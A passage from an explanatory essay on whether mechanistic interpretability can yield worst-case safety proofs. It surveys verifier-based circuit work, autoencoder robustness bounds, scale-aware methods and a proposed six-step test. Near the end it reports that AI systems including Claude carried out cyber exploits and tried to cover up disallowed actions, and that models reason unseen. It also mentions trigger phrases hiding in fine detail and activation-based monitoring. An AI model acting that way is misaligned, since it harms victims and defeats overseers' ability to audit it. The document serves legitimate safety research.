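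### Why small unexplained errors compounded

The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation left out. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. The largest singular value of this product is about 600 times the second largest, so ignoring all but the top direction causes little error. But multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation, and a shorter proof has to avoid it.

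Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the four matrices separately. The parts they left out were small and looked like noise. But unless we know how those parts interact, we have to assume in a proof that they combine in the most harmful way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of separate layers raises the same difficulty, but here it arises within a single attention head. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a neural network fail to build up. If so, a proof would have to check the details that the coarse account was meant to leave out. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens, which would be easier to obtain but would not protect against someone searching for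 exceptions.

### Proofs about larger networks

Later work has replaced hand-written proofs with automatic verifiers, programs that bound a network's outputs over a continuous region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses one to find circuits in small image classifiers and in a network from an aircraft taxiing benchmark. A circuit here is a part of the network that gives nearly the same outputs as the whole when the remaining activations are fixed. The verifier runs the circuit and the network side by side, much as Xiang and Shao did with a network and its replacement.

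They compared circuits chosen by testing sampled inputs with circuits that the verifier had checked over a small region around each input. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits chosen by sampling, depending on the dataset, stayed within the permitted error throughout the region. The verified circuits all did, because the verifier had checked for this, and they were only slightly larger. But finding a verified circuit took about 50 minutes on the CIFAR-10 images, compared with a fraction of a second by sampling.

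A second test is closer to lumpability. Hadad and colleagues let the activations outside the circuit take any values that some input in the region could produce, and required the output to stay nearly the same. This resembles the check on unmapped variables in the Causal Abstraction Error, except that it covers a whole region instead of a random sample. The usual methods choose circuits by setting the outside activations to zero or to their averages, and between 33% and 63% of the circuits chosen this way passed.

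Even a proof that covers every input can leave more than one correct account. In a small example from Hadad and colleagues, one circuit computes a bit $x_2$ directly, while another computes $x_1$ and $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, then XORs the two to get the same bit.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a verifier to parts of language models. They studied transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation state from a small number of active features. Researchers often label each feature and use the active features to describe what the model is processing.

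These descriptions were sensitive to small changes in wording. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after each change, measuring overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. In the worst layer, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the overlap from 1 to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. In GPT-2's autoencoders, rephrasing the whole sentence lowered it to 0.05. Some of the drop may reflect changes in the model itself, since GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements.

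They then calculated an upper bound on how far any coordinate of a stand-in's output could be from the original, over a region of activation states around a sentence. For GPT-2, the bounds were larger in later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the increase was not just a weakness of the verifier. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's bound in the objective cut the bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to remain among the top 20.

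These results are guarantees about components of a language model, but they do not yet guarantee its behaviour. Ladner and Althoff built the region at each layer from the activation states of sampled paraphrases, and did not prove that every paraphrase produces a state inside it. To connect the layers, they would have to show that every state leaving one layer's region falls within the next layer's region. For the layer-6 autoencoder, the regions they can verify are about five times too small, and they present verification of the whole model as a future goal. The bounds also measure how well a stand-in imitates one activation state, not whether a coarse map merges states correctly. A stand-in that imitates the model well could still lack a feature for the behaviour that matters.

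### Scale-aware interpretability

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a different way to control what a coarse account discards. They borrow from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe the same system at different scales. Each step averages out some fine detail and adjusts the remaining description so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Physicists call a detail relevant if its influence grows as the steps repeat, and irrelevant if its influence fades.

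If a network's discarded details were irrelevant in this sense, errors would fade instead of compounding. If each layer halved the effect of earlier errors, a budget of 0.0008 would allow a defect of 0.0004 in every layer, however deep the network. That is 16 times the defect per layer that the same budget would allow in a 32-layer account if errors neither grew nor faded.

So far this is a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that modern networks strictly fit the physical theory. They still need to identify a suitable notion of scale, which is distance or energy in physics but could be length of text, depth in the network or something else in a language model. They also need to determine when details at one scale can safely be ignored at the next, and aim for "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" of this.

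Safety claims are particularly difficult for the approach because a method that learns from typical data which details are irrelevant could discard the information that determines whether a forbidden output occurs. A trigger phrase, for example, may be a few tokens in a long text, so it looks like fine detail, and it has no effect on ordinary inputs. A worst-case guarantee would have to show that no permitted input amplifies such a detail.

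### A test procedure

The methods available so far suggest a test with six steps:

1. Choose the observable, the limit and the set of inputs, and write the claim as an inequality. There is no formula for an output such as dangerous advice, so the observable might have to be a classifier's score. The classifier's own errors would then use up part of the margin.
2. Limit the coarse map before seeing any results, for example to linear maps with a fixed number of macro-variables. Fit the same kind of map to an untrained network for comparison.
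3. Measure the closure defect at each layer on held-out inputs, and then on deliberately difficult ones. These should include paraphrases, unfamiliar topics and inputs that an automated search finds by trying to make the defect as large as possible.
4. Intervene by swapping macro-variables between inputs and by changing details that the account ignores. Report results separately for activation states far from the reachable ones.
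5. Calculate an upper bound on the account's error in the observable over the whole set of inputs.
6. Add this bound to the account's highest prediction and compare the total with the limit.

If the total is above the limit, the claim may still be true, but researchers would need a better account, a tighter bound or a smaller set of inputs to prove it. The table shows what researchers have and have not demonstrated for each step.

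| Step | Demonstrated | Not demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Accuracy of toy transformers, safety of collision-avoidance advice | A formal definition of open-ended harm |
| 2. Limit the map | Rotations on small language models, linear maps on biochemical models | A limit that excludes every misleading map |
| 3. Measure the defect | Held-out formulas for a two-layer transformer | Closure of an account of a large language model |
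| 4. Intervene | Small language models and simulated systems | Reliable detection of rare failures |
| 5. Bound the error | One-layer transformers, small image classifiers, single components of GPT-2 | A useful bound for a whole language model |
| 6. Compare with the limit | 18 collision-avoidance networks proved safe | Any large language model |

Nobody appears to have carried out all six steps on a single language model. Without the fifth step, the first four could still show that an account is wrong, or support a statistical claim about a particular distribution of inputs, but they could not support a claim about every permitted input.

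### The case against expecting guarantees at scale

The networks in these proofs are far simpler than current language models. Gross and colleagues studied networks with one attention head, on a task with a known answer, and the proofs that took less compute to check guaranteed much less accuracy than the networks actually had. A large model has many heads and layers, along with the MLPs and normalisation that their networks lacked. Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2025 that proving nontrivial properties of large, general AI systems would take far more understanding than interpretability could provide. For systems that act in the world, a proof would also need a mathematical description of their surroundings, and such a description may not exist.

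Better tools for writing proofs would solve only part of this problem. Ladner and Althoff used generative AI to write some of their code and to translate their proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, so AI could make proofs much easier to produce. But no prover, however capable, can find a short reason why a network's small errors cancel out if none exists.

Two leading companies have also moved away from the most ambitious form of interpretability. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gives more weight to research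 likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Anthropic's team therefore wants to monitor activations directly, but does not yet consider this reliable enough to be the main defence. These judgements about priorities don't show that guarantees are impossible, but they suggest that researchers with access to some of the most capable models expect faster progress from other approaches.

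In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He reports that with ordinary improvements in architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in an older model. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, it would help researchers choose macro-variables, but a proof would also need to bound how far each neuron's behaviour departs from its description.

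A coarse account might be useful for monitoring even without a proof. Researchers can measure the closure defect at every layer for a given input by comparing the actual next macrostate with the one the account predicts, so they would not need to know all the reachable states in advance. An unusually large defect would suggest that the account does not describe what the network is doing on that input. This use is untested on large language models, and its value would depend on how often harmless inputs also produce large defects.
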